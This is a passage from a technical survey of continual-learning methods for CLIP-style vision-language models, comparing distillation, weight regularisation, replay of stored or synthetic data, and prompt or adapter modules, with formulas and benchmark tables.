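The teacher's distribution $\bar p$ is the fixed target, and the loss is lowest when $p$ equals it. Zheng and colleagues print the formula with the two distributions swapped, so the teacher's is inside the logarithm. Taken literally, their version would favour overconfidence over agreement. If the teacher gives two texts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the printed loss is 0.61 when the current model agrees and 0.36 when it puts all its probability on the first text. The swap is probably a notation error, since their stated aim is to keep the distribution stable. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Stage Knowledge Integration of Vision-Language Models for Continual Learning*, write the same kind of loss with the teacher as the target.

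A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, works in the other direction. It takes one text at a time and compares how the two models spread probability over the images in the batch. The training loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss on the new task and $\lambda=1$. Both distillation terms depend only on similarities between images and texts, so the two encoders may still rotate together, as they may under Mod-X, which copies the previous model instead of the original one.

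The full method also constrains the weights directly, in two ways described below. The table compares the full method with earlier ones on MTIL. iCaRL, an older method for image classifiers, stores selected examples from earlier tasks and distils from the previous model.

| Method | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Plain sequential training | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
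| LwF | 56.9 | 64.7 | 74.6 |
| LwF-VR | 57.2 | 65.1 | 76.6 |
| iCaRL | 50.4 | 65.7 | 80.1 |
| ZSCL | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

ZSCL ended within 1.3 points of the original model on Transfer and had the highest Last score in the table. For comparison, eleven separate copies of CLIP, each fine-tuned on one dataset, average 89.2. ZSCL scored almost the same in the random order, with 64.2 on Transfer and 83.4 on Last. Most of the benchmark consists of photographs like those in ImageNet, so a high Transfer score is weaker evidence about performance in domains far from the reference images.

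ZSCL's advantage over a frozen CLIP depends on the benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues split CIFAR-100 into 10 class-incremental steps, ZSCL finished at 73.7% accuracy and the frozen CLIP at 65.9%. With 50 steps, ZSCL finished at 67.4%, only 1.5 points above the frozen CLIP, while plain fine-tuning fell to 18.9%.

### What the reference data contribute

Zheng and colleagues varied one component at a time in a simpler version of the method, which had no constraints on the weights and used sentences made from ImageNet's class names. This simpler version scored 56.8 on Transfer, 69.2 on Avg. and 83.0 on Last.

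Transfer depended strongly on the choice of texts. It was 51.8 with only the class names of the current task, 58.9 with 13,000 web captions, and 58.7 with 1,000 sentences of random words from CLIP's vocabulary. A list of aircraft names constrains an image vector only along the directions that separate aircraft, so the vector can still move in all the others. Varied text constrains more directions, whether or not it makes sense. Ding and colleagues had also found random text nearly as good as real captions.

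The choice of images affected zero-shot ability less than one would expect from the argument for a reference set. Distilling on the current task's own images gave a Transfer score of 56.7, almost the same as ImageNet's 56.8. Flower photographs alone gave 54.7, and a random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images gave 56.3. ImageNet helped more on the other two metrics, where distilling on the current task's images gave scores almost three points lower. This is probably because distilling on those images trains the model to keep its old outputs for the same images it is supposed to relearn.

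Zheng and colleagues also tried distilling from the model as it stood after the previous task, the usual choice in continual learning. Transfer was 53.9 and Last was 80.7, compared with 56.8 and 83.0 when the teacher was the original CLIP. A teacher taken from the previous task has already drifted a little, and the student inherits that drift and adds to it. The lower Last is more surprising, because the original CLIP was never trained on the earlier tasks, so distilling from it does not directly preserve what the model learned from them. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a well-preserved feature space makes later tasks easier to learn.

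Distilling in only one direction did nearly as well as distilling in both (56.5 from image to texts, 56.7 from text to images). Penalising the distance between old and new vectors did far worse, at 47.6. This fits the geometry described in the previous section, because such a loss penalises a harmless rotation of the whole space as strongly as a harmful movement of one encoder.

### Why replaying downstream data can hurt

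iCaRL's scores in the table above are instructive. Compared with LwF, which stores nothing, it gained 5.5 points on Last and lost 6.5 on Transfer. The stored examples come from the same narrow datasets as the training that caused the erosion. Going over them again strengthens the separation of classes already learned, and pushes the shared weights further in the directions those classes need. No stored aircraft photograph contains evidence about how CLIP used to recognise food.

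iCaRL and LwF differ in more than replay, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Select and Distill*, found the same pattern on eight datasets. Averaged over eight training orders, iCaRL forgot learned tasks slightly less than LwF but lost more zero-shot accuracy, 12.9 points against 10.0. Both did much better than plain training, which lost 21.2. Replaying downstream data is therefore better than no protection at all, but it protects the wrong thing if the aim is to keep CLIP general.

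### Averaging weights and penalising their movement

Weights from different moments of training offer different compromises, because early ones retain more zero-shot ability and late ones do better on the new task. WiSE-FT, a method from research on robust fine-tuning, exploits this by mixing the original weights $\theta_0$ with the fine-tuned weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

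The result is sensitive to $\alpha$, and a developer who has no test data for future tasks has no good way to choose it. Zheng and colleagues instead keep a running average during training. Every 100 updates they take a snapshot $\theta_t$ of the weights and fold it into the average:

$$\hat\theta_t=\frac{1}{t+1}\,\theta_t+\frac{t}{t+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1},\qquad \hat\theta_0=\theta_0$$

The weights $\hat\theta_t$ are the plain mean of all $t+1$ snapshots. Over a single task of 1,000 updates, the starting and final models each count for one eleventh of the mean. Changing the interval between snapshots to 1 or 10 updates made little difference.

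ZSCL also adds a penalty on the squared change of every weight, $\sum_i(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$, where $\bar\theta$ is a set of reference weights. This penalty, which treats all weights equally, had blocked new learning in the digit experiments of Kirkpatrick and colleagues but was useful in CLIP.

| Components | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.6 | 55.9 | 77.3 |
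| Distillation | 58.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| Distillation, WiSE-FT | 61.7 | 71.6 | 83.3 |
| Distillation, running average | 62.2 | 72.6 | 84.5 |
| Distillation, weight penalty | 67.6 | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| Distillation, weight penalty, WiSE-FT | 67.7 | 74.2 | 81.9 |
| Distillation, weight penalty, running average (ZSCL) | 68.1 | 75.4 | 83.6 |

The running average beat WiSE-FT by only about half a point on Transfer and one or two points on Last. However, the comparison favored WiSE-FT, because Zheng and colleagues reported its results with the best $\alpha$ they found. They also mixed in the previous task's weights rather than the original CLIP's, because the original weights diluted what the model had just learned.

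Distillation recovered 14.3 of the 24.8 points of Transfer that plain training lost. Adding the weight penalty recovered another 8.7 points, and then adding the running average recovered only 0.5. Much of ZSCL's near-complete recovery on Transfer therefore comes from the weight penalty, which also lowered Last by about a point.

Without the penalty, training on MNIST lowered zero-shot accuracy on pets from 83.3% to 50.4%, and accuracy on flowers, which the model had already learned, from 96.1% to 66.3%. With it, the same training lowered pets by 3 points and flowers by 4. Grey handwritten digits are unlike anything in the reference set, and adapting to them apparently disturbed the whole unpenalized model. Two tasks later, that model's flower accuracy was back at 92.4%, although it had not trained on the flower dataset again. The encoders had probably kept the information about flowers while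 its alignment with the class names was temporarily off.

### Two teachers

The original CLIP cannot teach what the model has learned since. Yu and colleagues therefore used two teachers, the original model $g_0$ and the latest one $g_{k-1}$, in a method that the survey by Liu and colleagues lists as DualTeacher. It has no access to earlier training images, so it looks for similar ones in the reference set. For each reference image $x$ it measures the distance $d(x)$ between the two teachers' vectors. A large distance means that training has changed how the model represents such images, which suggests that an earlier task contained something like them. The distance determines a score between 0 and 1,

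$$\eta(x)=\sigma\left(\frac{d(x)-\delta}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\delta=0.2$ and $\gamma=1/6$. The score then divides the distillation between the teachers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dual}}=\sum_{x}\eta(x)\,\lVert g_{k-1}(x)-g_k(x)\rVert+\left(1-\eta(x)\right)\lVert g_0(x)-g_k(x)\rVert$$

After training on aircraft, the average distance was 1.06 for aircraft images and between 0.07 and 0.17 for the seven other datasets. By the formula, an aircraft image at that distance scores 0.99, and a food image at 0.09 scores 0.34. Yu and colleagues also multiply the latest model's term by nine because few reference images score high. The latest model therefore has more weight even on food images, but the two teachers differ so little there that it hardly matters which one the student follows.

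The table gives their results for one order of the eight datasets. Forgetting is the largest drop on each learned task, averaged over those tasks, and zero-shot loss is the same average for tasks not yet learned.

| Teacher | Forgetting | Zero-shot loss | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 5.3 | 2.5 | 81.4 |
| Latest model | 2.6 | 3.4 | 83.6 |
| Both, weighted by $\eta$ | 1.7 | 1.6 | 84.5 |

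Here the latest model was the better single teacher for final accuracy, whereas Zheng and colleagues had found the original better on every metric. The two studies used different datasets and losses, but the most important difference may be that Yu and colleagues froze the text encoder, which leaves the latest model less room to drift. Freezing it may also explain why penalizing the plain distance between vectors worked for them after failing in ZSCL. If the vectors for the class sentences are fixed, any rotation of the image vectors is harmful, so it is correct to penalize it.

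Zhang and colleagues objected to the reference set because it takes up memory and computing time, and because the choice of set affects the results. Their method, MulKI, also distils from the original and the latest model, but only on the current task's data. It computes an average image vector, or prototype, for each class. The student must match its teachers' image vectors, the similarities between those vectors and the prototypes, and the probabilities that link images and prototypes to class names.

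### Preserving relations among examples

ZSCL's distillation compares images with texts, but not images with other images or texts with other texts. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (a different Zheng from the author of ZSCL) added those comparisons in *Adapt without Forgetting*, with a method called AwoForget. AwoForget treats images and texts as points in a graph and distils both image-text similarity and each point's neighbourhood within its own modality. It also uses two teachers and adjusts their influence for each example. *Proxy-FDA*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning vision models, supports the use of neighbourhoods, arguing that matching features one by one can be too strict and still miss the structure around them.

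Cui and colleagues changed the content of the lesson rather than the choice of teacher. Their method, DKR, is for matching images with captions and distils from the model of the previous stage, which is often wrong about new data. DKR checks each row of that model's similarity matrix, after converting it to probabilities. If the correct match ranks first, the row stays as it is. If both the old and the current model rank a wrong match first, DKR sets the correct entry to 1 and rescales the row:

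$$\tilde M_{ii}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq i}M_{ik}},\qquad \tilde M_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{1+\sum_{k\neq i}M_{ik}}$$

A row with 0.2 for the correct match and 0.5 and 0.3 for two wrong ones becomes 0.56, 0.28 and 0.17. The correct match now has the highest value, and the ratio between the wrong ones is unchanged. If only the current model is right, DKR shrinks the wrong entries according to the current model's confidence and again sets the correct entry to 1.

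Cui and colleagues trained CLIP on five captioned collections in turn, from COCO to satellite images. Averaged over the collections and both directions of matching, recall at 1 was 36.7% with plain training, 41.9% with Mod-X and 43.3% with DKR, close to the 43.7% of joint training. Distillation without correction reached 41.2%, so the corrections added about two points.

After training on the e-commerce data split into five parts, DKR had an image-to-text recall of 51.7% on COCO, 1.6 points above the original CLIP and 4.6 above Mod-X. The figures for the rival methods are identical to those Ni and colleagues had published, so Cui and colleagues probably copied them, and differences in training may explain part of the gap. More generally, *Beyond Classification*, a 2026 study of continual retrieval, reports that earlier evaluations were too narrow and overstated performance, and that standard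 class-incremental methods brought no meaningful gains on a wider range of images.

### When the original model is a poor teacher

Distillation from the original CLIP assumes that the model's predictions are worth keeping. That is reasonable for the food dataset, where CLIP scores 88.5% before fine-tuning, but less so for datasets where its initial accuracy is low. The table shows ZSCL's accuracy on four of these weaker datasets when training follows the alphabetical order.

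| Accuracy (%) | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned on this dataset alone | ZSCL, just after training on it | ZSCL, end of sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.3 | 62.0 | 55.1 | 40.6 |
| Textures | 44.6 | 79.5 | 76.2 | 70.5 |
| Satellite images | 54.9 | 98.9 | 97.8 | 94.8 |
| MNIST digits | 59.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

The model learned MNIST well even though its teacher, CLIP, is weak at recognizing digits. This is probably because the reference set contains hardly any digits, so distillation seldom trains the student to copy CLIP's mistakes about them. The model also retained this ability through later training. In the random order, eight more datasets followed MNIST, and accuracy on MNIST still ended at 97.6%.

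ZSCL did much worse on aircraft. It learned less about them than ordinary fine-tuning did, then lost almost half of what it had gained. Aircraft came first in the alphabetical order, with ten tasks after it, but even in the random order, where only four tasks followed, accuracy ended at 45.0%. The weight penalty explains part of the problem. Without it, the model reached 63.5% just after training on aircraft and ended at 46.0% in the alphabetical order and 55.2% in the random one. The task itself may explain the rest. Ten digits are easy to tell apart, whereas a hundred aircraft types differ in small details that the original CLIP barely captures, so distilling from it does little to preserve them.

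A second teacher helps only if the method selects it for some of the reference images. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that their method would rarely select the latest model, and might not prevent forgetting, if the earlier tasks were unlike the reference set, as medical images would be. Zheng and colleagues left to future work the case where a developer wants to correct something false or outdated that CLIP learned in its original training. Distillation from the original model would work against that correction wherever the reference data relate to the subject.

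## 2022 to 2025: replaying stored, synthetic and compressed data

Distillation from the original CLIP protects what the model knew before the sequence began. Replay can also protect what it has learned since. An image classifier's replay memory holds labelled images, but a vision-language model learns from image-text pairs, and it is less obvious which part of each pair must be replayed.

A shift in an image's vector does harm only if it moves the vector relative to the text vectors, so old images alone cannot reveal cross-modal drift. Replay for a dual encoder therefore needs both image and text data, and a record of which images and texts belong together. That record can be a stored caption, or a class name from which a generator makes a new image. If the image encoder is frozen, its output vectors for old images never change, so a statistical description of those vectors can replace the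 images.

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers tried replaying stored, synthetic and compressed data. Liu and colleagues call the reuse of real data explicit replay and the use of generated substitutes implicit replay. Keeping real examples takes up storage and raises privacy concerns. Replaying a small set of them many times also makes overfitting more likely, meaning that the model fits the stored examples rather than the tasks they came from.

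### IncCLIP: stored pairs and generated texts

In *Generative Negative Text Replay for Continual Vision-Language Pretraining* (2022), Yan, Hong and colleagues trained a small CLIP from scratch on two million captioned web images that arrived in four parts. A separate classifier had sorted the images by ImageNet class, so that each part covered a different 250 classes. Their method, IncCLIP, keeps a random sample of the image-text pairs seen so far, equal to 10% of the whole dataset, and mixes it into later training.

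The contrastive loss learns from wrong captions as well as right ones, and a small memory supplies few wrong captions about old subjects. IncCLIP generates more. It draws a batch of stored pairs, picks two captions and blends their token vectors, the numerical form in which the text encoder receives words. It then adjusts the blend by gradient descent to reduce a penalty on its similarity $s$ to each stored image, averaged over the batch:

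$$\ell(s)=\begin{cases}s_{\min}-s & \text{if } s<s_{\min}\\ 0 & \text{if } s_{\min}\le s\le s_{\max}\\ s-s_{\max} & \text{if } s>s_{\max}\end{cases}$$

For example, if the lower limit $s_{\min}$ is 0.2 and the upper limit $s_{\max}$ is 0.3, a similarity of 0.25 adds nothing to the loss, while 0.1 and 0.4 each add 0.1. The lower limit makes the text hard to tell from a correct caption, and the upper limit stops it from becoming one. The resulting sequence of vectors need not correspond to actual words.

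IncCLIP adds these texts to the image-to-text half of the loss as 256 extra negatives. They have no paired images, so they are left out of the text-to-image half. Flawed synthetic examples can bias a model when they are treated as correct matches, but using these texts only as negatives avoids this problem because they only have to mismatch the image. IncCLIP also distils the previous model's image-text similarities and caps the growth of the weights.

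| After four parts (%) | Average of eight classification datasets | ImageNet | Flickr30K image-to-text recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 16.3 | 14.5 | 17.5 |
| IncCLIP | 21.6 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Joint training | 32.6 | 30.0 | 35.7 |

IncCLIP did better than simple replay but remained far below joint training. The generated texts account for only part of the gain. With the weight cap alone, replay reached 16.0% on ImageNet. Distillation raised this to 17.7%, and the texts added the last 1.2 points.

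The size of the memory mattered more than the generated texts. IncCLIP's ImageNet accuracy was 12.8% when it stored 1% of the data, about 19% with 10%, 23.6% with 20% and 28.3% with half. Doubling the memory from 10% to 20% raised accuracy about four times as much as the generated texts did.

### TiC-CLIP: pre-training on nine years of web data

If more memory keeps helping, a developer with enough storage might keep all the data. Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) tested this at the scale of real pre-training in *TiC-CLIP*. They added dates to 12.7 billion image-text pairs collected from the web between 2014 and 2022, and gave them to the model in seven yearly steps, with the earliest years merged into one. Every method tested had the same computing budget at each step. The comparison model, called the Oracle, was retrained from scratch at every step on all the data so far, with a budget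 that grew accordingly.

The dates also made it possible to measure how well older models handle newer data. On matching images with texts from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data end in 2020, scored about 8% lower than open models trained on newer data. The gap was wider for captions that mention COVID-19. On a time-stamped version of ImageNet classification, the average difference was only about 1%, but it was about 4% for motor vehicles. On standard ImageNet tests, OpenAI's models were slightly more robust, so a fixed benchmark may not reveal that a model needs updating.

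The best simple recipe was to continue training from the latest model and replay all the old data. It performed about as well as retraining from scratch and used 2.5 times less compute according to the paper's abstract, or 2.7 times less in the paper's plotted comparison. However, it still requires storing all the old data. Garg and colleagues note that this can be expensive and that data expiry rules may forbid it, so they also tested methods with limited memory.

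IncCLIP and the ten-million-pair experiment by Ni and colleagues stored only some of the earlier data or none, and both ended far below joint training. TiC-CLIP stored all of it and closed the gap. Its web images also changed gradually from year to year, whereas IncCLIP's data was divided into parts with separate sets of classes. A later study, FoMo-in-Flux, examined alternatives to replay for continual pre-training. According to Liu and colleagues, it analysed regularisation, adapters and model merging.

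### GIFT: images made from class names

Most users of CLIP have neither its original data nor the space for a large memory, but they can download an image generator. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data is an Elegant GIFT for Continual Vision-Language Models*, used Stable Diffusion, which produces images from text, to replace both the original data and the data of earlier tasks. Their method, GIFT, stores only class names, starting with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and adding more as the model learns new tasks. Before each task, GIFT draws names at random, puts them into the prompt "a photo of a {class}." and generates 1,000 images, which it deletes after the task.

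Each synthetic image comes with its sentence, so a batch gives a similarity matrix with known true pairs on the diagonal. GIFT uses this matrix in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITA}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the classification loss on the new task. The distillation term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}$ uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to compare the current model's matrix with the previous model's, along rows and columns. It resembles the penalty in Mod-X, but the pairs come from old subjects instead of the new task.

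The alignment term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITA}}$ is meant to correct errors that the previous model would pass on. It pulls the current matrix towards the identity matrix, in which every image matches only its own text. For row $i$, the divergence from the identity reduces to $-\log p_{ii}$, where $p_{ii}$ is the probability of the true text. The term is therefore CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss applied to synthetic pairs, up to a constant factor.

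Wu and colleagues set $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$. Raising $\beta$ to 1 lowered Last from 85.0 to 82.4. They attribute the drop to overfitting to the synthetic images. Repeated class names may also contribute, because when a batch contains two images of the same class, the identity matrix marks a correct match as wrong.

GIFT also limits changes to the weights. EWC's estimate of each weight's importance goes out of date as the weights move, so GIFT recalculates it at every update $j$ from the gradient of the two replay terms:

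$$F_i^{(j)}=\left(\frac{\partial\left(\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{CD}}^{(j)}+\beta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITA}}^{(j)}\right)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

The penalty is the sum of $F_i^{(j)}(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$ over all weights, where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the weight's value after the previous task. Training already produces the gradients needed for $F_i^{(j)}$, so recalculating it adds little computation. Compared with a fixed estimate from 256 synthetic samples, recalculation raised Transfer from 68.0 to 69.3, while Last changed little, from 86.2 to 86.0.

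On MTIL, GIFT scored 69.3 on Transfer, 77.3 on Avg. and 86.0 on Last, beating ZSCL by 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4 points. The next table builds up to GIFT, starting with an equal penalty on all weight changes. The last two rows use the importance-weighted penalty instead.

| Components | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight penalty only | 61.0 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| With alignment | 63.5 | 70.5 | 78.6 |
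| With distillation | 68.3 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| With distillation and alignment | 68.9 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| Distillation, importance-weighted penalty | 68.7 | 77.0 | 85.8 |
| Distillation, alignment, importance-weighted penalty (GIFT) | 69.3 | 77.3 | 86.0 |

Most of the gain comes from distillation. The old model's full set of similarities guides training better than image-caption matches alone, and adding the alignment term to distillation improves the result by only a few tenths of a point.

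Synthetic images were not the main reason for the advantage over ZSCL. Wu and colleagues also ran GIFT, with the equal weight penalty, on other images:

| Images for distillation | Transfer | Avg. | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real ImageNet images per task | 69.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| 1,000 synthetic images, ImageNet classes only | 68.3 | 75.5 | 83.7 |
| 1,000 synthetic images, ImageNet and learned classes | 68.9 | 76.6 | 85.0 |

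GIFT beat ZSCL even when it used real ImageNet images instead of synthetic ones, and it needed far fewer of them. Synthetic images of the same ImageNet classes did slightly worse than real ones. Synthetic images of classes from earlier tasks raised the Last score by 1.3 points, but with 3,000 images per task, their lead over real images on this score shrank to 0.2 points.

The choice of image subjects may also explain why the ZSCL and GIFT results disagree about the best teacher. Zheng and colleagues, testing ZSCL, found the original CLIP a better teacher than the previous model on both Transfer and Last. With GIFT, the original CLIP was marginally better on Transfer (69.1 against 68.9) but much worse on Last (80.1 against 85.0). GIFT replays images of classes the model has since learned, and on those images the original CLIP trains the model towards older, weaker predictions. ZSCL's reference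 images seldom show such classes, so this problem arises less often.

GIFT's Transfer score is almost equal to the original model's 69.4 because gains on some datasets offset losses on others. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 59.4% to 69.9% on MNIST, but fell from 64.7% to 57.7% on cars and from 54.9% to 49.4% on satellite images. The method also depends on Stable Diffusion being able to generate realistic images from class names, which it does poorly if its training data contained few examples of the class or if the user's images come from an unusual instrument.

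### CGIL: sampling image vectors instead of images

Frascaroli, Panariello and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP with Generative Latent Replay*, avoided generating images altogether. Their method, CGIL, freezes both of CLIP's encoders and learns the distribution of each class's image vectors. When a task arrives, it passes every training image through the image encoder once and groups the vectors by class. For each class it then trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a small pair of networks. The VAE's encoder turns a vector $z$ into a distribution $q(h\mid z)$ over shorter codes $h$, and its decoder reconstructs $z$ from a code. The standard loss is

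$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(h\mid z)}\left[-\log p(z\mid h)\right]+\mathrm{KL}\left(q(h\mid z)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so decoding a random draw from that distribution produces a new, plausible image vector.

CGIL keeps the decoders and discards the rest. It samples about 15,000 vectors for every class learned so far and uses them to train prompts, which are adjustable vectors placed before the class name at the input of the text encoder. Training moves each class's text vector towards its own image vectors and away from those of other classes. A decoder from the first task remains valid at the last because the image encoder never changes. If later training moved the image vectors, the stored decoders would no longer match them.

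Frascaroli and colleagues tested CGIL on five class-incremental datasets: cars, birds, satellite images, skin diseases and varied renderings of ImageNet objects. They also replaced the VAEs with other models of the vectors, which shows how much detail about a class such a model has to keep.

| Final accuracy (%) | Average of five datasets | Skin diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 55.5 | 26.6 |
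| Prompts trained in sequence, no replay | 66.0 | 37.1 |
| Replay from one Gaussian per class | 76.8 | 51.9 |
| Replay from a mixture of Gaussians | 83.0 | 62.4 |
| Replay from diffusion models | 85.5 | 69.0 |
| Replay from VAEs (CGIL) | 86.2 | 73.0 |
| Prompts trained on all real data together | 86.3 | 73.6 |

A Gaussian records only the mean of the vectors and how their dimensions vary together, which was enough for about half of the gain from replay. Vectors sampled from VAEs were nearly as good as the real data for training prompts. The skin disease results are the most informative, because CLIP encodes little about the subject and the simple descriptions of the vectors lost the most there.

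CGIL also raised accuracy on classes it had not yet learned, from 55.3% for frozen CLIP to 70.3% on average. It uses the ordinary prompt "a photo of a {class}." for those classes, so their text and image vectors have not changed. The gain must come from the learned classes, whose improved text vectors match fewer images of other classes.

Each class needs its own decoder of about 2 MB, the size of 14 small uncompressed colour images, so the 1,201 classes of MTIL would need about 2.4 GB. Storing the real vectors can take less space. The CLIP model in these tests produces vectors of 768 numbers, and about 650 of them fit in 2 MB. The bird dataset has only about 60 photographs per species, so all the vectors for a species would take up less than a tenth of the space its decoder does. A generative model fitted to so few vectors may also reproduce some of them closely, which would weaken any claim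 to privacy.

### Visual question answering: VQACL and QUAD

Replay was first tested outside contrastive encoders on visual question answering, where the model generates an answer from an image and a question, so there is no similarity matrix to preserve. VQACL, introduced in 2023, is both a benchmark for this task and a replay method. *No Images, No Problem* (Marouf, Tartaglione and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's two levels. On VQAv2, a large collection of questions about photographs, the model learns ten types of question in turn, such as counting, colour and location. Within each type, it meets five groups of objects in sequence. Training leaves out one group for every type, and a second test covers these unseen combinations of question type and object group. A model might have to count buses after learning to count other things and to name the colours of buses.

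VQACL's own method uses explicit replay, storing images with their questions and answers. Liu and colleagues explain that it separates each example's features into a part specific to that example and a part shared across examples. It updates the shared part by grouping examples around prototypes, or typical feature vectors.

*Symbolic Replay* (2022) replaces stored images with scene graphs, which are structured lists of the objects in a picture and the relations between them. Its benchmark, CLOVE, changes either the surroundings, such as from shops to workplaces, or the skill required, such as from recognising objects to reading text in a scene.

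QUAD (Marouf and colleagues) stores only questions. Suppose the model has learned to count and is now learning colours from pictures of cars. QUAD pairs a stored question about cars, such as how many there are, with a new picture, and the current model is trained to match the previous model's answer probabilities. The previous model's answer may be wrong, but it will usually be a number. This prevents a typical failure of sequential training, in which the model answers a counting question with a colour because it has learned the latest task's answers too thoroughly.

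A second term preserves attention, the weights with which a transformer decides how much each word or image region influences the others. QUAD penalises differences between the attention weights of the old and the new model on these recombined pairs. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{Att}}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$ matches the answers, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{Att}}$ matches the attention weights, and $\lambda=0.5$.

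The results below are for VQAv2. All the replay methods store 5,000 items, about 1% of the training questions. Forgetting is again the average of each earlier task's largest drop.

| Method | Stored items | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting | New combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | None | 14.9 | 30.8 | 11.8 |
| EWC | None | 15.8 | 30.6 | 12.8 |
| Simple replay | Images and questions | 37.0 | 6.0 | 33.8 |
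| VQACL | Images and questions | 37.5 | 7.0 | 35.4 |
| QUAD | Questions | 39.3 | 4.9 | 40.0 |
| Joint training | All data | 51.6 | – | 51.1 |

EWC barely improved on plain fine-tuning, while replaying a memory of 1% of the data more than doubled final accuracy. VQACL's additions to simple replay gained only half a point on the standard test. QUAD did best, and its lead was largest on new combinations, probably because asking old questions about new objects trains the model on such combinations.

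Stored images may still be useful. QUAD outperformed the methods that store images only when it combined answer matching with its attention term. Answer matching alone reached 30.7%, well below simple replay, and the attention term alone reached 13.3%, worse than no protection. A fair test of stored images would add both terms to a method that replays complete examples, but none of the replay methods in the comparison uses both.

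QUAD's lead over VQACL was also smaller on NExT-QA, a set of questions about videos, where QUAD scored 31.7 and VQACL 30.9 on the standard test. In the paper's tables, VQACL scored higher on new combinations, 33.9 to 33.2, but the text attributes the higher score to QUAD.

Storing questions takes far less disk space than storing images, but it reduces the memory needed during training by less than 5%, because weights and gradients take up most of that memory. Storing only questions also keeps pictures of people out of the saved data. Marouf and colleagues caution that this does not stop an attacker from reconstructing training data from the model. A question typed by a real user can also contain private details.

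QUAD was weakest on questions that depend on fine visual detail, such as those about an object's type. The old model's predictions on new images preserve little of what it learned from earlier ones. For such tasks, Marouf and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of representative images after all.

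## 2022 to 2025: prompts, adapters and experts added to a frozen CLIP

Like CGIL, many methods from 2022 onwards kept CLIP frozen and stored new knowledge in small added modules. Later tasks cannot damage a module they do not train, but the system has to choose a module for each image at test time. A photograph of an aeroplane needs the module trained on aircraft, and an image unlike any in the training tasks should probably go through the original CLIP alone.

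### Prompts chosen by similarity

L2P (Learning to Prompt), a 2022 method for image classifiers, stores new knowledge in prompts, which are a few trainable vectors placed in front of the transformer's image tokens (one for each patch). S-liPrompts, from the same year, trains separate prompts for each domain and gives them to both of CLIP's encoders.

Tang, Tian and colleagues, in *Mind the Interference*, describe how such methods choose prompts at test time. Each set of prompts has a key $I_i$, a vector that represents the images of its task. L2P learns its keys during training, and S-liPrompts obtains them by clustering image vectors. For a new image $x$, the frozen encoder computes the vector $f(x)$, and the system takes the prompts with the most similar key:

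$$s=\arg\max_i\,\langle f(x),I_i\rangle$$

This rule always returns some prompts, even for an image unlike all the training data. A system that has learned only aircraft and textures must give a picture of food either the aircraft prompts or the texture prompts. These prompts interfere with CLIP's own processing because each token's attention weights in a transformer layer add up to one. If a token attends equally to two image patches, each patch has a weight of 0.5. Adding one prompt with the same score lowers both patches to 0.33, which changes the image's vector even though CLIP's parameters stay the same.

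Tang and colleagues' method, DIKI, avoids this by computing attention to the new vectors separately and adding the result to the original output:

$$O=O_{\text{CLIP}}+m(x)\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK_r^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V_r$$

$Q$ holds the queries of the original tokens, $K_r$ and $V_r$ are trainable keys and values, and $d$ is their dimension. $V_r$ starts at zero, so the addition has no effect before training. DIKI also fits a Gaussian distribution to the image vectors of each learned task. The factor $m(x)$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when $x$ is improbable under all of these distributions, so CLIP processes an unfamiliar image almost as it would without the addition.

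Cross-modal drift can occur even when both encoders are frozen, because trained prompts still move the text vectors. In *CLAP4CLIP*, Jha, Gong and Yao (2024) trained text prompts on successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes. At each step, the text vectors of the first group turned further away from the frozen image vectors, and an ordinary adapter on the text features did not prevent this. In their method, the text vectors first attend to the image vectors. Small task-specific adapters then output a mean and a standard deviation for each class's text vector instead of a single fixed vector. Sampling from this distribution gives several predictions for one image, and their spread indicates how uncertain the model is, which helps detect images of new classes. The method also replays stored examples.

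### MoE-Adapters: experts, routers and a selector

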